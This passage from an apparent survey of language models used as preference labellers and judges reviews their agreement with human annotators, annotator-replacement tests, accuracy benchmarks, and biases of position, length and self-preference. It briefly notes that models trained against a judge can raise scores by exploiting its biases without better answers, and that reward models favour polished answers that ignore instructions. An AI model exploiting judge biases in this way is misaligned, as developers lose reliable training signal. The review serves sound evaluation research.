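This does not show a decline, because the search models were probably closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and GPT-4.1 saw each pair in only one order. Its order-dependent verdicts therefore counted as choices, while GPT-4's counted as ties. Still, a labeller that almost never calls a tie will produce confident labels for pairs that people cannot tell apart, and those labels may depend on something irrelevant, such as length or layout. Averaging soft labels over both orders would help with some of these pairs.

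Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* describes a model trained to write research plans, used much more careful human labels. They recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with those of the original model on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted to each judgement. Three language models then judged the same pairs:

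| Judge | Agreement with the expert majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |

The margins of error are wide, at around ten points for the agreement rates, but the first two rows still illustrate chance correction well. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, so a judge could match them often just by favouring that model. On the full set of goals, Gemini picked the trained model's plans 80% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking picked them 62% of the time, which would explain why Gemini has a similar agreement rate but a lower kappa. Claude is a more extreme case. It agreed with the experts 78% of the time on which plan better met the stated requirements, but its kappa was slightly below zero, so chance agreement must have been about 80%.

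The experts also often disagreed with each other, despite spending 45 minutes on each judgement. They were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals, and chose the trained model's plan on 31 of those. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring that plan, whatever the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Tied scores make this comparison rough, though, and GPT-5-Thinking could hardly have reached a kappa of 0.44 if the experts had shared no judgement about individual plans.

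Goel and colleagues also had the experts mark whether each plan met a list of specific requirements. GPT-5-Thinking had matched the experts best on comparisons, but it matched them worst on this task, agreeing on only about 39% of the marks. The experts tended to accept a requirement as met if the plan addressed it at all. GPT-5-Thinking was much stricter and accepted at most 29% of the requirements they had accepted. Excessive strictness does less harm in a comparison than in a yes-or-no mark, because in a comparison it lowers the scores of both plans. An agreement rate measured on comparisons therefore does not hold for rubrics, even with the same judge, experts and plans.

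### Flaws in the human labels

All these figures use human labels as the standard, so errors in those labels can make a model look better or worse than it is.

Some of GPT-4's disagreements with people may have been the people's mistakes. When a labeller in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues sometimes showed them GPT-4's verdict and explanation. The labellers called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. On first turns without ties, GPT-4 also agreed more often with the researchers' votes (92%) than with the recruited labellers' (85%), perhaps because the researchers took more care.

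But people may also change their vote because an explanation sounds good. The study had no control in which some labellers saw an equally fluent argument for the worse answer, so it is unclear how much of the 34% was error correction rather than persuasion.

Crowd workers also have biases, and those in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers. In one evaluation, they compared several models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human labels, won 55.1% of the time, and ChatGPT won 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think ChatGPT scored lower because it had been instructed to keep its answers short. With their simulated labellers, ChatGPT won 61.4% of the time and a similar LLaMA model won 46.8%. They count this as one of two places where the simulation got the ranking wrong, though they also say they wouldn't expect so small a model to beat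 ChatGPT by much. In this case, the simulated labels were probably better than the human ones.

Confidence and flattery also affect human judgments. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied the assertiveness of answers and found that this affected how many factual errors people reported. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it.

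GPT-4 could easily share human labellers' preferences, because it was trained with RLHF on human rankings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is why such models match human preferences so well. If the people who ranked the answers favoured confident prose, GPT-4 may have learned to favour it too, which would raise its agreement with human labels without making its own labels more accurate.

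Some labels recorded as human may come from language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of workers on an Amazon Mechanical Turk summarising task had used a language model to do it. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to cheat, but pasting two long answers into a chatbot is still quicker than reading them. Where workers do this, the agreement rate partly measures agreement between language models.

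### Tests for replacing an annotator

To judge whether an agreement rate is high enough, a developer needs to know how well another person would have done. Without that comparison, the 78% labeller accuracy that Lee and colleagues reached on summaries could be excellent or poor. Two statistical tests make the comparison explicit.

The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025, leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining annotators. The model's score gets a small bonus because the model is much cheaper than a person, and the model passes if it then matches or beats at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to label every item, which limits its use for preference datasets, since these tend to use a large pool of people who each label a few pairs.

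Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*, published in November 2026. Their test needs at least three human labels per item, but it does not matter who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Measure how well the three labels agree across the sample. The test uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score like kappa that can handle any number of labellers.
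3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's label, and measure the agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times (300 in the experiments). The model passes if the following holds in about 95% of the repeats:

R_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − R_human) > R_human

R_human is the agreement among the three people, and R_mixed is the agreement after the replacement. The middle term is the allowance for the model, which may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If R_human is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.04, and R_mixed must stay above 0.56.

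Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with one standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task usually mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one dataset, CEBaB, and none passed on four others. On a dataset about loneliness, for example, agreement between people was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 when even the best model's labels were included.

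MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chat answers, is closest to the labels that Peng and colleagues wanted from GPT-4. Agreement among its human annotators was only 0.28. Replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. A rise means that the model is closer to the annotators' shared view than a typical annotator is. As in the example with the 90% majority, it doesn't mean that the shared view is right.

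A pass means much less when people hardly agree at all. Consider a model that labels at random. After the replacement, only one of the three pairs of labels is still between two people, so agreement falls to about a third of what it was:

| Human agreement | After adding a random labeller | Lowest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

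In the last row the random labeller is well within the limit, because people agreed so little that it could hardly lower their agreement. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random labellers never passed the test when human agreement was above 0.1, but some passed below that. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

Many preference datasets fall below that threshold. In the study, human agreement was below 0.2 on most datasets that compare model outputs, such as generated images, videos and speech, and it was 0.01 on one speech dataset. Replacing people with a model would do little harm to such a dataset, but mainly because the human annotators agreed so little with each other. The developer would do better to write clearer instructions or find better annotators before considering a model as a replacement.

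The test also treats the annotators as one group, which can hide disagreement between demographic groups. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all the annotators together. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx annotators.

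About 100 items with three human labels each are often enough, so a developer can run the test for a small part of the cost of a full human dataset. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has known right answers. On that dataset, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But CIFAR-10H contains pictures of everyday things like cats and lorries, which people label correctly 94% of the time, and a test based on agreement can't detect errors that the model shares with its annotators.

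## Accuracy where the right answer is known

A high agreement rate between GPT-4 and people could mean that both are usually right, or that they often make the same mistakes. Suppose two labellers each choose the correct answer on 70% of difficult pairs. They agree on 58% of the pairs if their mistakes are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and on every pair if they make exactly the same mistakes, but each is still 70% accurate in both cases.

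Shared mistakes are most likely on hard questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, point out that crowd workers with limited time struggle to check a program or a proof, and may choose whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a judge trained on human labels inherits their biases, so more labels from the same source would not expose the problem.

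Another way to test a judge is to collect questions with checkable answers, show the judge a right answer and a wrong one for each, and count how often it picks the right one.

### GPT-4 as a maths marker

Zheng and colleagues, whose study produced the "over 80% agreement" figure, also ran a small test of this kind. They had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20.

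Some of these failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve. In one example, it answered an elementary question correctly when asked separately, but accepted a wrong answer to it when grading. The answers in the prompt had misled it, because a language model bases its next words on everything in the prompt, including any mistakes in a worked solution.

Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures from 14 to 6. But the wrong answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes exactly. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt that left out the answers being graded, and pasted its solution into the grading prompt as a reference. That cut the failures to 3. Ten questions are too few to give precise rates, but the drop is large, and it took no information from outside GPT-4. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's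 labels are right just because it could solve the problems.

### Answers that only look better

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference datasets and edited or discarded any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the "adversarial" pairs, the wrong answer tends to look more impressive.

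The researchers made most of the adversarial pairs by finding or generating a second instruction that was similar to the first but asked for something else, then using a model's answer to it as the wrong answer to the first. If the first instruction asked for a short poem about autumn, the wrong answer might be a polished essay about autumn. In the largest group, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger source supplied the wrong one. The researchers then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders, dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. On a sample of 80, two team members who had not worked on the pairs agreed 94% of the time.

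GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Adding rules, such as prioritising the instruction over everything else, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%. Also asking GPT-4 to reason lowered it to 76.6%, because the reasoning often focused on the superficial merits of the wrong answer. Reasoning had helped in the maths test, where it produced a solution to check against. The best prompt combined the rules with criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote for each instruction. It reached 82.8%, well below the 95% agreement between the human experts on adversarial pairs.

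These pairs are in the benchmark because they fooled ChatGPT, so the natural pairs are a better guide than the 73% to GPT-4's accuracy on an ordinary dataset. But rare weaknesses matter more than their frequency suggests, because a policy in training drifts towards whatever its reward model overrates. Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm on the adversarial pairs. The one trained on human labels chose correctly on 38.0% of them and the one trained on simulated labels on 31.1%. Both did worse than chance, so neither kind of label had taught these reward models to put following the instruction above polished writing.

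Later models do much better on this kind of test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used LLMBar's method to build questions, each with one good answer and three that miss the point. The best reward model picked the good answer 98.4% of the time. Among general chat models used as judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.5%. Malik and colleagues did not filter out the pairs that weak judges got right, so their questions are probably easier than LLMBar's, although random guessing would score only 25%.

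### Good explanations with wrong results

In LLMBar, the wrong answer doesn't follow the instruction. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which both answers are meant to address the question but one gets it wrong. They had GPT-4o answer college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems several times each. When it gave both right and wrong answers to a question, they paired a right one with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge can't choose between them by recognising the better model's style.

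GPT-4o chose correctly on 50.9% of the answer pairs with a plain prompt, and on 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues call this barely better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and would score 50% only if it kept its first guess when the order changed.

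The test is also harder for GPT-4o than for other models, because it consists of questions on which GPT-4o contradicted itself. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers. A model also judges its own answers when a developer uses it to label them for training.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, soon did much better on JudgeBench than GPT-4o. o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest setting, with all 42 programming pairs correct. By September 2026, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had reported 93.5% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in *JudgeProfile*. They tested it on only a quarter of their JudgeBench pairs, so the comparison with GPT-4o is not exact, but the gap is far too large for the smaller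 set of pairs to explain.

### RewardBench and its successor

Developers also need to test reward models, since the policy learns from the labels through them. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark for this, and it can also test judges. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the benchmark has 2,985 prompts, and its answer pairs include adversarial pairs from LLMBar, pairs of correct and buggy programs, and pairs that test when to refuse.

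Tan and colleagues found that the best models already scored up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and programming questions. They suspect contamination, because developers widely use some of the same data to train reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

RewardBench 2 replaced most of the original benchmark's material with unpublished prompts from real users. Most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, from Skywork's reward model with only 8 billion parameters. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 76.5%.

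Precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", were the hardest part. Claude Opus 4 picked the answer that obeyed them 41.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9%. A few lines of code can check for the letter u without error, so there is little reason to use a language model for that check.

Cao and colleagues report 94.4% accuracy for Kimi K3 on RewardBench 2, but they converted the questions to pairs, which are easier. If comparisons were independent, a judge that is right on 94.4% of pairs would prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones about 84% of the time (0.944³). The figure is probably higher, because a judge that misunderstands a question is likely to get several of its comparisons wrong at once. Kimi K3 therefore seems to be at least level with Skywork's reward model.

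The right answers to the factuality questions in RewardBench 2 are not known for certain. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed, and spot-checked the rest. A false answer that both models labelled accurate could still count as right.

In one experiment, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets, one with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and one with 80,000 pairs that Skywork had selected from existing collections. The reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on factuality (74.3% against 62.9%) and much worse at spotting answers that missed the point (71.3% against 93.7%). GPT-4o's labels may well teach factual accuracy better, but GPT-4o had also helped to decide which answers counted as accurate, which could explain some of the factuality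 gap. It doesn't explain the second gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the labels may not be the cause.

### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

Checking an answer ought to be easier than finding one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs. Each cell gives the percentage solved, then the percentage judged correctly:

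| Model | All questions | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

The overall figures are very close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are strongly linked, but the closeness is partly a coincidence. Guessing picks the better of two programs half the time but solves hardly any programming problems, so equal percentages don't mean equal ability. GPT-4o's solving rate was also bound to be middling because the researchers had selected questions that it got right only some of the time.

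All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, but worse at judging programs than at writing them. A wrong program can look almost identical to a correct one, and the models could not run the code to check.

*No Free Labels* (2025) tests the link more directly by separating the questions a judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The researchers wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers from human experts, and added questions from MT-Bench. (They had to correct the MT-Bench references first, as 15 of 40 were faulty.) People then marked 1,200 answers from language models as correct or incorrect. When GPT-4o compared pairs of these answers, its agreement with the human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as follows:

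| GPT-4o's own attempt at the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

If the right answer is equally likely to be in either position, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to choosing correctly 89% of the time, and 0.30 to 65%. GPT-4o was therefore a poor judge on questions it couldn't answer, though still better than chance. Giving it its own answer as a reference, which worked so well for Zheng and colleagues, helped when that answer was right and seems to have hurt when it was wrong. The harm is somewhat uncertain because the margins of error in the bottom row are wide. A human-written reference nearly closed the gap between the two rows, and there is much less doubt about that effect.

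This problem is easy to miss in an average. If GPT-4o can answer 90% of the questions in a dataset, an accuracy of 89% on those and 65% on the rest averages about 87%. If it can answer only half of them, the average falls to 77%. The errors are concentrated in the hardest questions, where a developer trying to improve a strong model most needs good labels.

Human-written references worked better mainly because they were correct. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well once people had confirmed that they were right, so a developer can pay experts to check references instead of writing them. Skipping the check is risky because subtly wrong references led judges to reject correct answers and could be worse than no reference. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a wrong reference. When one swapped the definitions of annuities and IRAs, two American retirement products, GPT-4o pointed out the error and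 marked the correct answer as correct.

*SciEx* (2024), a study of university exams, seems to point the other way, since the stronger models graded the exams quite reliably though they were far from perfect at solving them. But that conclusion rests partly on grades for whole exams, where generous and harsh marks on separate questions can cancel out. A preference label concerns a single question, so its errors can't cancel out in this way. Reference answers generally improved the grading in *SciEx* as well.

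### Questions without an answer key

Accuracy tests are easiest to build for tasks with checkable answers, where preference labels are least needed. Companies need preference labels mostly for advice, explanations and essays, and a judge that scores 93.5% on exam questions and puzzles may not be especially good at judging them.

Written criteria can replace part of an answer key. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a model's grades had a correlation of 0.204 with those of human experts when it used a general prompt by someone without financial training, and 0.627 when it used a detailed rubric. Human graders using the rubric reached 0.965 with the lead expert, so the model still missed a good deal that they caught.

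Often there is no agreed standard. On Arena-Expert, a collection of human votes on expert-level prompts, Kimi K3 and the other judges listed with it matched the recorded preference only 59% to 66% of the time. The judges may be bad at the task, the voters may have been careless, or people may prefer different answers.

Cao and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements by having 21 models compare answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. They excluded two models that chose mostly by position. When two of the remaining judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. They agreed less about whether the final answer was correct (66.0%), so some disagreements were about facts. Others were about priorities, where the better answer depends on what the person asking wanted. Given two replies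 to a request for a home workout, eleven judges preferred one and eight the other. All 19 thought the second reply was more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight thought the first was more insightful.

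## Controlled tests for bias in model labels

Accuracy tests measure how often a judge is wrong, but not why. To test whether an irrelevant feature, such as the order of the answers, affects a judge's verdicts, researchers change only that feature and count how often the verdict changes. This requires no answer key, so it works for essays and advice as well as for arithmetic. However, it cannot detect errors that stay the same when the feature changes. It also works only if the change does not affect the answers' quality, which is easy to ensure when changing their order, harder when changing their length, and very hard when changing their author.

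### Position

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice. This gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers, which they showed to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

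Some inconsistency is understandable here, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But GPT-4 favoured the first position in 24 pairs and the second in 4, whereas a judge that was only guessing would favour each about equally often. Part of Claude's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of pairs and the second in 28.7%.

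The bias shrinks as the gap in quality grows. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and for 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude v1. The subject matters too. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of maths and coding pairs, but on only 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. Order therefore has the most influence on open-ended questions, where developers most need preference labels. (The steady maths verdicts were not necessarily right, as GPT-4's record as a maths marker shows.)

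Labelling each pair in both orders cancels the bias, but about a third of these close pairs would then become ties or near-ties. Zheng and colleagues also put three solved examples in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The remaining inconsistent verdicts split almost evenly between the two positions. However, the longer prompt cost four times as much, and GPT-4 agreed with people no more often. With GPT-3.5, the same examples moved the bias from the first position to the second.

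Newer models still show position bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on RewardBench. All nine leaned towards answer A, although the prompt warned them against position bias.

### Length

To test for bias towards longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in 2 (8.7%).

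This is a good result for GPT-4, but the padding was crude, and repetition is easier for a judge to notice than the extra length of an ordinary long answer. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with a fixed set also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked several models for either concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with the benchmark's fixed set, and its detailed answers won 64.3%.

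They corrected for this with a regression that predicts each verdict from three things:

P(model wins) = σ(quality + length + instruction)

The quality term is a constant for each model. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder than others for the model that supplies the fixed answers. The length term is:

length = φ × tanh(d / s)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences for that model, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. Because tanh flattens for large values, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation gets 76% of the maximum effect, and one that is longer by two gets 96%. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if a model has a quality term of −0.4 and its long answers add 0.8, it wins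 about 60% of comparisons on an average instruction before the correction and about 40% after it.

| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

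The correction works very well for the first two models. For the other two, the gap between concise and detailed answers only falls from about 14 or 15 points to 12, though it is smaller relative to the higher win rates. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information. The same is true of the original gaps, so the test probably overstates the bias.

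A check against human votes is more convincing. After the correction, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena's voters may well like long answers, so GPT-4 Turbo apparently favoured them even more than the voters did. The increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

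The correction also adjusts a model's average score and does not identify the individual comparisons that were decided by length. Dubois and colleagues suggested using a similar method in RLHF but did not test it. RLHF needs such a method, because the open models that lost the most places on the corrected leaderboard had been trained that way. Anyone who optimises a model against a judge can raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases, without improving the answers.

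### Self-preference and self-recognition

GPT-4 scored some of its own answers in Peng and colleagues' study and in UltraFeedback, and self-correction also requires a model to judge its own answers. A model that overrated its own answers would do harm in all three cases.

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also rated some other models higher than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

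Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, with summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Each model saw one of its own summaries next to someone else's, in both orders, and had to say which was better or, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. The scores are the average probability it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition:

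| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries and preferred them most strongly. It was also the best of the three models, so it may have written the best summaries, but the study did not check this against human ratings. Panickssery and colleagues point out that when two models judged each other's summaries, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. This means that on at least some articles each model preferred its own summary, even though they can't both have written the better one.

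To test the link between models recognising their own summaries and preferring them, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After fine-tuning on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.48 to 0.96, and its preference score rose from 0.43 to 0.97. Across many such runs, the preference score increased linearly with the recognition score.

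The straight-line relationship between recognition and preference scores is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two summaries. This lowered its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, which puts it on the same line. All these prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". A model trained on one question may well apply what it learned to the others, and the scores would then move together whether or not recognition causes preference. The researchers say their experiments cannot settle the cause.

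They also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with the names swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only lowered it from 0.94 to 0.89. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of names from that of style more cleanly. Its ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without names, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. With names, the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. A developer can avoid this part of the problem by leaving names out of the labelling prompt.

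### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because the answers were correct. The harmful cases, where a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, were mostly on questions that the judge could not solve. For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaces the answer key with the combined verdict of several strong models, and counts only how far a judge rates its own answers above that verdict. By this measure, reasoning models also favour their own answers.

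Neither method allows for the fact that judges are less reliable on questions they can't answer, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. Have the judge compare the two, and record the probability it gives to its own answer.
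3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and repeat the comparison.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because in step 3 the judge has no answer of its own to favour.

They applied this to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating the experiments of four earlier papers. In these examples, the middle column follows from the other two:

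| Judge and task | Probability for its own worse answer | Probability for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

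Across all 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Several of the larger models kept a substantial bias on exam questions, while for many smaller ones it disappeared or turned negative.

GPT-4's supposed bias also turned negative on the same two sets of articles that Panickssery and colleagues used. That result is based on only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse. GPT-4 gave a probability of about two-thirds to other models' summaries that GPT-5 had judged worse, so the two judges seem to disagree about summaries in general. The evidence for and against GPT-4 unfairly favouring itself is therefore weak.

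For someone who wants accurate labels, the error matters more than its cause. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong exam answers a 65.4% probability of being chosen over right ones. Without any self-preference, the figure would still have been 42.1%, which is very high. Hiding or disguising an answer's author cannot fix this remaining error.

Reasoning before the verdict might reduce self-preference, but the results conflict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, with their control in place, found that asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped in some cases and hurt in others, including for Qwen models and on MMLU generally.

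Self-preference may also be too small to change which model wins. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three judges ranked them in the same order. Claude ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral ranked both of the others above itself. But the models differed a good deal in quality, and a modest bias matters more when two answers are similar in quality.

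### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models trained on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies' answers against each other.

Their leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than on average across the two teachers. Suppose two equally good students each win 60% of the time according to their own teacher and 40% according to the other. Each student averages 50% and does 10 points better than that with its own teacher, so the score is 10/50, or 20%.

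The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, equivalent to a student winning about 62% of comparisons with one judge and 38% with the other. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero does not rule out bias, because if GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each would favour the other's student as much as its own, and the bias would not affect the score. A high score also does not show which judge is better, since the calculation uses no human labels.

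Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
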